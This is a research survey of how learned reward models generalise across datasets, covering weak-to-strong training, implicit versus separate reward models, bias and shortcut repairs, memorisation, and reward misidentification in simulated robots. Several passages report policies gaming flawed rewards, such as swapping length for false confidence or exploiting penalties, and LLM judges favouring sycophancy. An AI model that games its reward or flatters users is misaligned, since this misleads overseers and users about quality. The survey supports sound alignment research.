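If AI systems come to produce work that people cannot judge well, human labels will be like those of a weak teacher training a stronger student. Researchers imitate this with *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small language model labels comparisons for a larger one. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether the resulting reward models work on datasets they were not trained on.

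The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the training data with its original labels. The teacher labelled the other half, and a larger student model was trained only on those labels. The teacher and student were Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, or Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category.

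The table shows the accuracy of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Student, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Le and colleagues measure the student's gain over its teacher on the training dataset and on each new dataset. They also calculate a *net transfer score*, which is the gain on a new dataset minus any loss on the training dataset. Results for SEAM, an earlier method in which the strong model writes reasons before the weak model chooses a label, show why this score is needed. The SEAM student beat its teacher by 10.0 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.7 points behind on HelpSteer3, the training dataset,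 so its net score was −5.7.

Several students did better on familiar data than on other data. A Llama student trained to be more confident in its own predictions beat its teacher by 3.3 points on Anthropic Harmless but fell 0.3 points behind on RAIL. A Qwen student trained the ordinary way gained 1.5 points on Anthropic Harmless and only 0.5 on RAIL. The smaller of these differences may be noise, since accuracy varied by up to about 0.8 points between repeated runs.

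Le and colleagues conclude that success on familiar data can hide failure on new data. For ordinary training, their full results support a milder conclusion, that a student's advantage over its teacher usually carries over to new data, although the accuracy of both often falls. Students trained this way beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers to a new dataset, tied in one and lost the other by 0.04 points. The average gain over the teacher was 2.4 points on new datasets and 1.2 on familiar ones.

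The proposed remedy, ANCHOR, rests on the idea that a language model's original representations are useful for judging many kinds of text, and that training on one dataset distorts them. ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student for drifting away from it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the teacher's labels} + \lambda \times \text{drift}.$$

The drift is the average squared difference between the two models' last-layer representations of the words in the response. A mild penalty ($\lambda = 0.0001$) worked better than penalties 10 or 100 times as strong, probably because a strong penalty limits how far the student can adapt to the task. ANCHOR adds about 14% to training time but no overhead when the reward model is used.

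ANCHOR was the best method, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons. These comparisons overlap, because the net transfer score equals the gain on the new dataset whenever the student loses nothing on the old one. Still, cruder ways of limiting change, such as stopping training early, gave only part of the benefit in the setting shown in the table. ANCHOR also helped with choosing responses. On UltraFeedback, the ANCHOR student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four responses 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary student.

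One transfer remained clearly negative. After learning from HelpSteer3, the Qwen student with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%. A large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.4%, so bad labels from the teacher cannot be the main cause.

The same pattern holds on average. On a new dataset, ANCHOR students scored 5.45 points below large models trained on that dataset's original labels. Le and colleagues attribute 5.22 of those points to the change of dataset and only 0.23 to the weak teacher.

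Transfer may depend partly on how well the training comparisons cover those in the test. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measures this coverage, which it calls *connectivity*, for reward models tested on UltraFeedback. Models trained on HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) or PKU-SafeRLHF separated good from bad responses by fairly wide margins, but did worse than a model trained on comparisons from Reddit, which covered the test better.

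Weak-to-strong training is less reliable when the teacher has to label unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers on clear photographs and had them label corrupted ones to train a stronger model. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the stronger model ended up worse than its teacher. To address this, the researchers trained several teachers and learned how much weight to give each. They also applied this method to preferences, using teachers trained on comparisons about helpfulness to label comparisons about harmlessness. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative on preference tasks.

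### Separate and implicit reward models

Separate and implicit reward models generalise differently, even when they start from the same language model and learn from the same data with the same loss.

Lin and colleagues trained separate and implicit reward models on one of three datasets and tested them on five others. On data like the training data, neither kind had an advantage. On the other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit model's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

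Switching to an unfamiliar dataset lowered scores by at least 10 points, and using implicit rather than separate models lowered them by about 3 more. Averaged over the nine combinations of training set and language model that Lin and colleagues report, the separate models fell from 76.6% on familiar data to 66.3% on unfamiliar data, and the implicit models fell from 76.7% to 63.5%.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. They trained both designs on six language models with up to 8 billion parameters. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. To change the subject, they trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code.

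| Training data | Test | Separate | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | New wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

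The separate design did better with new wording, but the implicit one scored 10 points higher when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Training on mathematics did not improve either design's results on chat or code. Transfer was much better from Python to US history in GENIES, where the wrong answers were obviously wrong.

The proposed explanation is that implicit reward models rely more on the exact words. A separate reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. If "Yes" and "Sure" have similar representations, raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". An implicit reward model scores a response by how much more likely tuning has made it. Because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, making "Yes" more likely must make some other words less likely. If "Sure" drops from 30% to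 5%, its score falls by 0.18 points with $\beta$ at 0.1, even though it means the same as the answer people chose.

Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with one-word responses and fixed internal representations, an implicit reward model has exactly 50% accuracy on words that were not in its training data. They also prove that a separate reward model can get all of these words right if words with similar meanings have similar representations.

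They then tested it with realistic responses. Both designs learned to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. When the researchers replaced the sentences with paraphrases, the separate reward models still got every comparison right, while the implicit ones got about 2% right. That is far below chance, which means training had made the implicit models favour the wrong paraphrases.

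Some researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, because solutions are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward model recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the separate reward model. It could not produce a single correct route, so it had not needed to learn to produce routes in order to judge them.

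Reliance on exact words may also explain why the better of the two designs depends on the benchmark. Implicit reward models did better on RM-Bench, where a wrong response may differ from the right one by a single term, so sensitivity to particular words is useful. That sensitivity is less useful on RMGAP, where a reward model has to match a response's style to the request, and the separate model did better. This does not yet explain the implicit models' advantage on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues leave as an open question.

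### Training for transfer

ANCHOR is designed to preserve what a language model has already learned. Two other methods use information about the new domain, but neither needs human preferences from it.

Wu and Choudhury propose DIAL, which learns from labelled comparisons in one domain and unlabelled text from another. One part of the network learns to predict the labelled choices, and a second part, the *critic*, learns to tell the two domains apart. Training also adjusts the underlying language model's representations to make the domains as hard as possible for the critic to distinguish. If the critic can't distinguish English answers from Korean ones, a scoring rule learned from the English answers may also work on the Korean ones.

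A theorem gives the reasoning behind this:

$$\text{error in the new domain} \le \text{error in the old domain} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W,$$

where $W$ measures the distance between the two domains and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change from one response to a similar one. DIAL tries to reduce both terms on the right. The theorem assumes that one true scoring rule applies in both domains.

| Transfer | Ordinary training | DIAL | Trained on the new domain |
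|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal to informal writing (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset (accuracy) | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Essay fragments to whole essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL closed the whole gap between languages but only about a seventh of the gap between fragments and essays. On essays, a simpler method that also trained the model to write the preferred responses closed slightly more of the gap.

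DIAL can also help a reward model avoid a shortcut. In one experiment, the model had to find the odd one out among five foods. When four were fruits in every training example, ordinary training tended to produce the rule "choose what isn't a fruit", which often did no better than chance on other foods. DIAL also used unlabelled examples with other foods and learned a rule that carried over to them. But making the domains look alike doesn't guarantee the right rule. Wu and Choudhury note that if the training examples contain fruits and one vegetable, and the new examples contain vegetables and one fruit, DIAL could align the two domains and still learn "choose what isn't a fruit", which would pick a vegetable instead of the fruit in the new examples.

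The second method, *meta-learning*, makes transfer part of the training objective. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) trains a reward model in rounds, each of which uses one of several domains and has two steps. The first step tunes a policy on example answers from that domain, giving more weight to answers that the reward model scores higher. When $\beta$ is 1, an answer that scores one point more gets 2.7 times the weight. The second step checks whether the tuned policy ranks people's preferred answers first, and adjusts the reward model to improve the ranking. The reward model learns to give scores that are useful for tuning policies in many domains.

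Jia tested the method on product reviews and Reddit answers, leaving some domains out of preference training each time. Policies tuned with the reward model ranked 86% of review pairs and 75% of answer pairs correctly in the domains left out. On average over 18 Reddit domains, GPT-4 chose the policies' answers 67% of the time over the answers that Reddit users had preferred. For policies tuned with an ordinary reward model on the same new domains, the figure was 60%.

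The method still needs example answers from each new domain, so it doesn't help where nobody has written good ones. The results measure the reward model and the tuned policy together. All 18 domains are sections of one website where readers vote in the same way, which makes transfer between them easier than transfer to people with different standards.

### Different preferences or a failure to generalise

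A model's accuracy can fall on a new dataset because the model generalises poorly or because the new raters want different things from the original ones. Most of these experiments treat any fall as a failure to generalise. Suppose one group of raters likes thorough answers, another likes brief ones, and they agree on 70% of pairs. A model that reproduced the first group's choices perfectly, even on new pairs, would score 70% on the second group's choices, and the 30-point drop would be due entirely to the raters' disagreement.

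The datasets that Le and colleagues used differ in several ways. People made the comparisons in Anthropic Helpful, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. RAIL compares responses on several criteria for responsible AI, while PKU-SafeRLHF compares them on safety. The prompts and responses also differ. The average preferred response is 56 tokens long in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues acknowledge that these differences all occur together and that their experiments can't separate the effects.

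Comparing a reward model with one trained on the target dataset only partly separates poor generalisation from other causes of a lower score. The large Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 79.3% on that dataset and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a fall of 18.3 points. A model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself scored only 72.6% there, so 6.7 of those points reflect choices that are harder for any model to predict. The rest could come from poor generalisation or from raters who wanted something else, because the second model had learned both the target raters' preferences and their subject matter. The elicitation measure in GENIES has the same limitation when the source and target labels follow different standards.

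Averages over a category can hide differences between datasets. Le and colleagues found that switching datasets lowered the scores of large models trained on original labels by an average of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness drop is small partly because some transfers raised scores. A Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. A difference in preferences would normally favour the model trained on the target dataset, so something else, such as noisier training labels, must have outweighed that advantage.

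To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could have two groups of raters judge the same two sets of responses, train a reward model on one group's choices about one set, and test it on all four combinations of group and set. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Test responses | Group A's choices | Group B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 75% | 66% |
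| News summaries | 72% | 63% |

If the model learned from group A's choices about Reddit summaries, its accuracy falls 3 points when the summaries change to news and another 9 when the group changes to B. An ordinary test across datasets would show only the total fall from 75% to 63%. The researcher would also need to train a model on group A's choices about news, in case those are harder to predict, and to repeat some questions to measure how consistent each person is. A further check is how often the groups agree. If group A's choices match group B's on 64% of the news summaries, the reward model, at 63%, predicts group B's choices almost as well as group A's choices do.

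Some experiments already hold the preferences fixed. Razin and colleagues kept the original labels when they paraphrased and translated responses, and the accuracy of separate reward models still fell from 75.2% to 66.5%. This drop is a failure to generalise unless the rewriting removed the qualities that had made one response better. The DIAL experiments also kept the labels on translated comparisons, and models trained in the ordinary way scored about 4 points lower on them.

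Lin and colleagues also ran two tests that kept the source of judgements the same. In one, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries judged by the same labellers. In the other, they kept the prompts, generated new responses with a different language model, and had GPT-4 label them by the same procedure as before. Separate reward models did better than implicit ones in both tests, so differences between raters can't explain that gap. The summarisation data already include the judgements for group A's column in the table, and the rest could be filled in by having a second group judge the same summaries.

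## What reward models pick up instead of the preference

A reward model that fails on new data has often learned a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with people's choices in the training data but isn't the reason for them. If labellers choose thorough summaries, which tend to be long, a reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone. Researchers who train robots on preferences see the same kind of error and call it causal confusion.

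A correlation between score and length doesn't prove that a reward model uses length as a shortcut, because longer answers may be better. Diagnostic studies therefore change one thing at a time. Some rewrite a response to change a single feature and measure how much the score changes. Others remove a comparison from the training data and measure how the model's prediction for that comparison changes.

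Statistical adjustment takes fewer resources but is a weaker method. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) used GPT-4 to label 19 features in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then estimated how much each feature adds to a small reward model's score with the others held constant. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. The reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs it had trained on. Shortcuts may not explain most of these errors, since many of the human labels may be doubtful. On pairs the model got wrong both before and after training on these data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs the model got right both times.

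### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, removed comparisons from two datasets of chatbot conversations. They used 57,900 comparisons from PRISM, in which about 1,400 people scored replies from 21 language models, and 137,000 from Community Alignment, in which about 770 English-speaking participants picked the best of four replies from the same model.

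For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models on overlapping groups of participants. Each person's comparisons went into 20 of the training sets and stayed out of the other five. The memorisation of a comparison is

$$\text{memorisation} = \bar P(\text{human choice} \mid \text{trained on it}) - \bar P(\text{human choice} \mid \text{held out}),$$

where $\bar P$ is the average probability that the reward models give to the response the person chose. If the average is 90% for models that trained on the comparison and 35% for the rest, memorisation is 0.55. If the figures are 90% and 88%, memorisation is only 0.02, because the other comparisons had already taught the models the same answer.

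The researchers then measured 84 features of each response, such as its length and politeness, and combined them with the datasets' records about participants and chatbots. Together these explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

Much of what the reward models memorised was pairs that the person had found easy to judge. The further apart someone rated two replies, the more confidently the models predicted that choice after training on it, but a wider gap hardly helped them on pairs they had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the subtle ones. The training method may explain part of the result on PRISM, where the loss included the size of the gap, but the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not. Some choices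 may also have been easy for the person but hard to predict from the text because they depended on personal taste, in which case the models could fit them only by memorising.

On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written the replies. The reward models ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as the participants did, so a recognisable writing style became a clue to quality. When a person preferred a reply from a generally unpopular model, the reward models often predicted the choice wrongly unless they had trained on that choice. The clue is useful within PRISM but could mislead a reward model when a new chatbot writes well in an unpopular style.

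One model wrote all the replies in Community Alignment, so the dataset offers no such clue. The reward models still did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics. They conclude that the reward models memorised a by-product of how the dataset was collected. But few people with that level of education joined in the first round, so the group may instead have wanted different things from a chatbot.

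The reward models also relied more on simple features for unseen comparisons than for training comparisons. They gave higher scores to longer and more complex replies, and to replies that complied with the request. When a person chose a refusal or a very short reply, sometimes a single word, the models often had to memorise that choice to predict it correctly.

These were small reward models, built on a language model with 1 billion parameters, and they correctly predicted only 63% of unseen choices on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. The researchers deliberately trained them for three passes through the data, although one pass gave better accuracy, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. A reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave results that correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, with slightly more memorisation. Verhoeven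 and colleagues draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters, and they note that the associations they found between features and memorisation don't prove cause.

### What happens when one feature changes

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) directly varied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. Because rewriting itself leaves traces, GPT-4o also rewrote each exaggerated version back to a plain one, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted as the human choice.

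The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%, compared with 50% expected from random choice. On jargon and vagueness, the four reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. But a strong preference for a feature is not always an error. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs but disagreed with people in only about 15%, because most people liked the lists too.

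The reward models were all trained on the same comparisons, in which the researchers found mild versions of some of these leanings. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a bonus of 0.18 points. Even a bonus this small can decide nearly every pair of otherwise equally good responses. The study counts how often the exaggerated version wins, not by how much, so its percentages don't show how large the biases are.

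The same study tested three commercial language models as judges. They chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did.

### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2. To isolate the effect of length, it used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An unbiased reward model would score the concise answer above the wrong one as often as it did the padded answer.

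An older model, based on a network called DeBERTa, did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padding, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

All five reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty, scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models' choices also depended on the correct option's position in a list.

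The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. This is a more serious fault than favouring a flattering tone, which Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models do about as much as people do.

Every reward model was also sensitive to writing style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response was of a language model's style by how much more probable it was under that model than under nine others. The correlation between this measure and the reward score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. This agrees with the PRISM result, and may partly explain why reward models work better for policies from their own family.

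### Removing a known shortcut

One fix is to retrain the reward model on examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons where neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept the original choice as the correct label. The table shows how this retraining changed the reward models' disagreement with people.

| Feature | What the rewrite adds | Change in disagreement |
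|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Many unspecific claims | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | Needless technical terms | −17.1 points |
| Length | Redundant phrases | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Praise and agreement | +3.8 points |
| Lists | Numbered or bulleted points | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the first RewardBench hardly changed. The repair made the models worse on lists and sycophancy because they had not been overrating either one. The new examples trained the models to give lower scores to lists that people liked. Developers therefore need to compare a model's scores with people's preferences before deciding to correct a feature.

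A second repair penalises the reward model during training if its scores follow a named feature. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this for several features at once. One part of their penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_j \text{corr}(\text{score}, \text{feature}_j)^2,$$

where the features include length, variety of vocabulary and a sycophancy rating from GPT-4o. On RM-Bench, the correlation of the scores with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero. Average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best earlier model in their comparison. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong response is longer or better formatted, accuracy was still only 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

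A low overall correlation can hide a bias among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to rank. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested a published length correction that had cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. After the correction, the four leading reward models gave longer responses to the same prompt lower scores, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

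A third repair leaves the training alone and changes the model's internal representation of a response, which is a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues average the representations of padded answers and of concise ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that stands for padding. They then remove that direction from each new response:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

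Suppose a response measures 3 units along this direction, and the final layer adds 0.2 points to the score for each unit. Removing the direction completely ($\alpha = 1$) lowers the score by 0.6 points.

For the DeBERTa model, the method reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the accuracy of best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty on uncertainty.

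The method failed for sycophancy. The internal direction for agreement also carried useful information, because agreeing with a user is right when the user is right. Removing it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. Full removal can also discard useful information about confidence. For one Skywork model, the correlation between the stated confidence it favoured and the correctness of its answers rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but for another it fell from 0.35 to 0.13.

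*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the weights of the final layer. The method prepares one edit for each named feature, then applies the edits for the features that most influence the scores on a new dataset. It doesn't need to know which responses people preferred there. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for the better of two retraining methods. Accuracy rose by 18.0 points on a set of real votes where style conflicts with the human choice, and by 6.9 points on a third test of bias.

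A test can make a repair look better than it is if people chose the response the reward model was biased against in every pair. For example, if people always chose the plainer response, a reward model that always marked down formatting would score 100%, but it would fail wherever people chose the formatted one. Liu and colleagues also checked policies trained with an edited reward model. These policies were less wordy and less sycophantic, and a separate language model rated their responses about the same in quality.

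### Why other shortcuts remain

Each of these repairs needs someone to name the feature first. *DynaCF* (2026) observes that many existing methods depend on fixed rules or predefined shortcuts. The reward model can still use any feature that nobody named, including one that is correlated with a named feature. For example, longer responses usually have more paragraphs, so a model that can no longer use length may be able to use the number of paragraphs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length and number of paragraphs as separate biases.

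Removing one bias can also expose another that it had been cancelling out. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for the extra words in a careful qualification and subtracts 0.4 because the answer sounds less sure. A policy trained on these scores gains 0.1 points by including the qualification. If a developer removes the length bonus, including it loses the policy 0.4 points, so the policy will learn to sound more certain than it should.

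Lamparth and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and a penalty on response length. As they increased the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the Llama model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

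The researchers conclude that the policy had switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. The penalty may also have caused some of the harm directly, because qualifications take up words and short answers leave less room for reasoning. Either way, checking only length would have made the repair look successful.

In another worst-case result, they prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't always show whether a repair worked, shifted the problem to another feature, or overcorrected. In their proof, the reward model, the repair and all the test results stay the same, and the outcome depends only on the developer's starting policy.

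To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to use the repaired reward model to train a language model or select responses, then measure the quality of the resulting responses and any change in their other features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of repairs, and none reported all of this evidence. Even a developer who collected all of it would learn only about the features they chose to measure.

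Some newer methods search for shortcuts without a predefined list. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response above another. They test each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores moved as predicted for 38–48% of the trained model's reasons, depending on the models used, and for 35–38% of GPT-4o's. The developer must still decide which of the confirmed behaviours are unrelated to quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for unstable features inside the reward model, using a network that breaks the model's representations into simpler parts.

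Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an automatic search of RewardBench 2 found that length and formatting often reveal which responses are wrong in the Focus domain. A reward model could therefore do well there by penalising long, heavily formatted answers, without checking whether they address the question. The search did not test whether any reward model does this.

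The search tested 95 candidate features for precise instruction following and found no superficial cues. That domain may have none, or it may have some that the search could not express. For example, a search for length and formatting would probably not have found the mentions of goblins that turned up in a deployed chatbot.

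## Experiments with robots and simulated agents

Simulated robots allow a stronger test of learned rewards than chatbots do. Nobody knows the true score of most chatbot answers, so researchers can check a language reward model only against more human choices or another model. In simulation, the researcher usually writes the true reward, hides it from the learning method, and can later compute it for any behaviour. Researchers can therefore test whether training a policy on the learned reward produces the right behaviour, in addition to testing whether that reward predicts comparisons.

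Knowing the true reward also helps to find the cause of a failure. If the learned reward scores a failed policy above a successful one, the learned reward is wrong. If it scores the failed policy lower, the learned reward may be fine and the training algorithm may have failed to find the better behaviour.

### Accurate predictions and wrong behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested reward models on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers took an expert policy, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 runs of each task. A program then compared every pair of runs by their true reward, which gave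 52,326 error-free comparisons per task.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one (45 against 3 in Reacher), so the error was in the reward.

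The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recorded runs, and the policy moved the joints far faster than in any of those runs. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model could predict choices from the signed distance between spoon and mouth. The score rises as this distance falls from 10 cm in front of the mouth to 5 cm and then to 0, and it keeps rising at −5 cm, when the spoon is past the mouth.

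The held-out runs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training runs. They contained almost no examples of the behaviour that the policies later learned, so accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

### What makes the failure more likely

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policy but didn't help in Feeding, where the reward model was misusing a relevant input, the distance to the mouth.

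Missing inputs reduced performance more. When the reward model had no information about the food's location, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that information. In Itch Scratching, performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the spot. The reward model already received the positions and forces needed to calculate this, but had not learned to combine them.

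Label errors also led to much worse policies, even though the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, success never rose much above 1%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for behaviour unlike the recorded runs, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty and did even worse. In a preliminary test, they added comparisons over 50 rounds, each time using the policy's latest behaviour, and performance stayed poor. Christiano and colleagues had found such comparisons necessary in 2017, but this test suggests they are not always enough.

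The failure did not occur in every environment. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and the reward learned from the largest dataset scored the better policy higher.

Other researchers deliberately build a misleading cue into the training data. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used pairs of runs in which a simulated arm handled either the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The run with the larger cube was always preferred, and in the picking task that cube was always red. The reward model ranked 98% of such pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. A version that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, far below chance, which shows that it had mostly learned to prefer red.

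Hwang and colleagues then attached a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the reward model to base its prediction on the part of its representation that matches the reason. When the model learned from two tasks together, adding reasons raised its accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap from 60% to 82%. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy was still 78%. In a separate experiment, reasons raised accuracy on a task left out of training from 55% to 66%. But a program wrote these reasons, and people's own reasons may be vague or wrong.

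Choosing comparisons more carefully can help too. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid worlds with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model can learn to reward calm water wherever the agent stops. The paper's method selects runs that should reduce the model's uncertainty most and sorts them into a full ranking. It raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a world with lava, but barely changed the result when the agent had to find the right door.

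### Using a learned reward to train a new agent

A learned reward can successfully guide the policy trained alongside it but fail to guide a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and used them to train new policies from scratch. In HalfCheetah, training the original policy for longer while the reward was being learned improved that policy but made the new ones perform worse. This is probably because a well-trained policy produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons used to learn the reward include little of the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with.

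In a small grid world, averaging five reward models removed the problem. A single model sometimes gave very high scores to places the original policy had hardly visited, and the average had fewer of these falsely high scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results for rewards that a developer writes by hand and then corrects with human feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction.

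Testing only in the original environment can hide such errors. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that differed greatly from the true one and still produced an equally good policy in two grid worlds, but would have failed completely in another.

### Carrying preferences over to a new task

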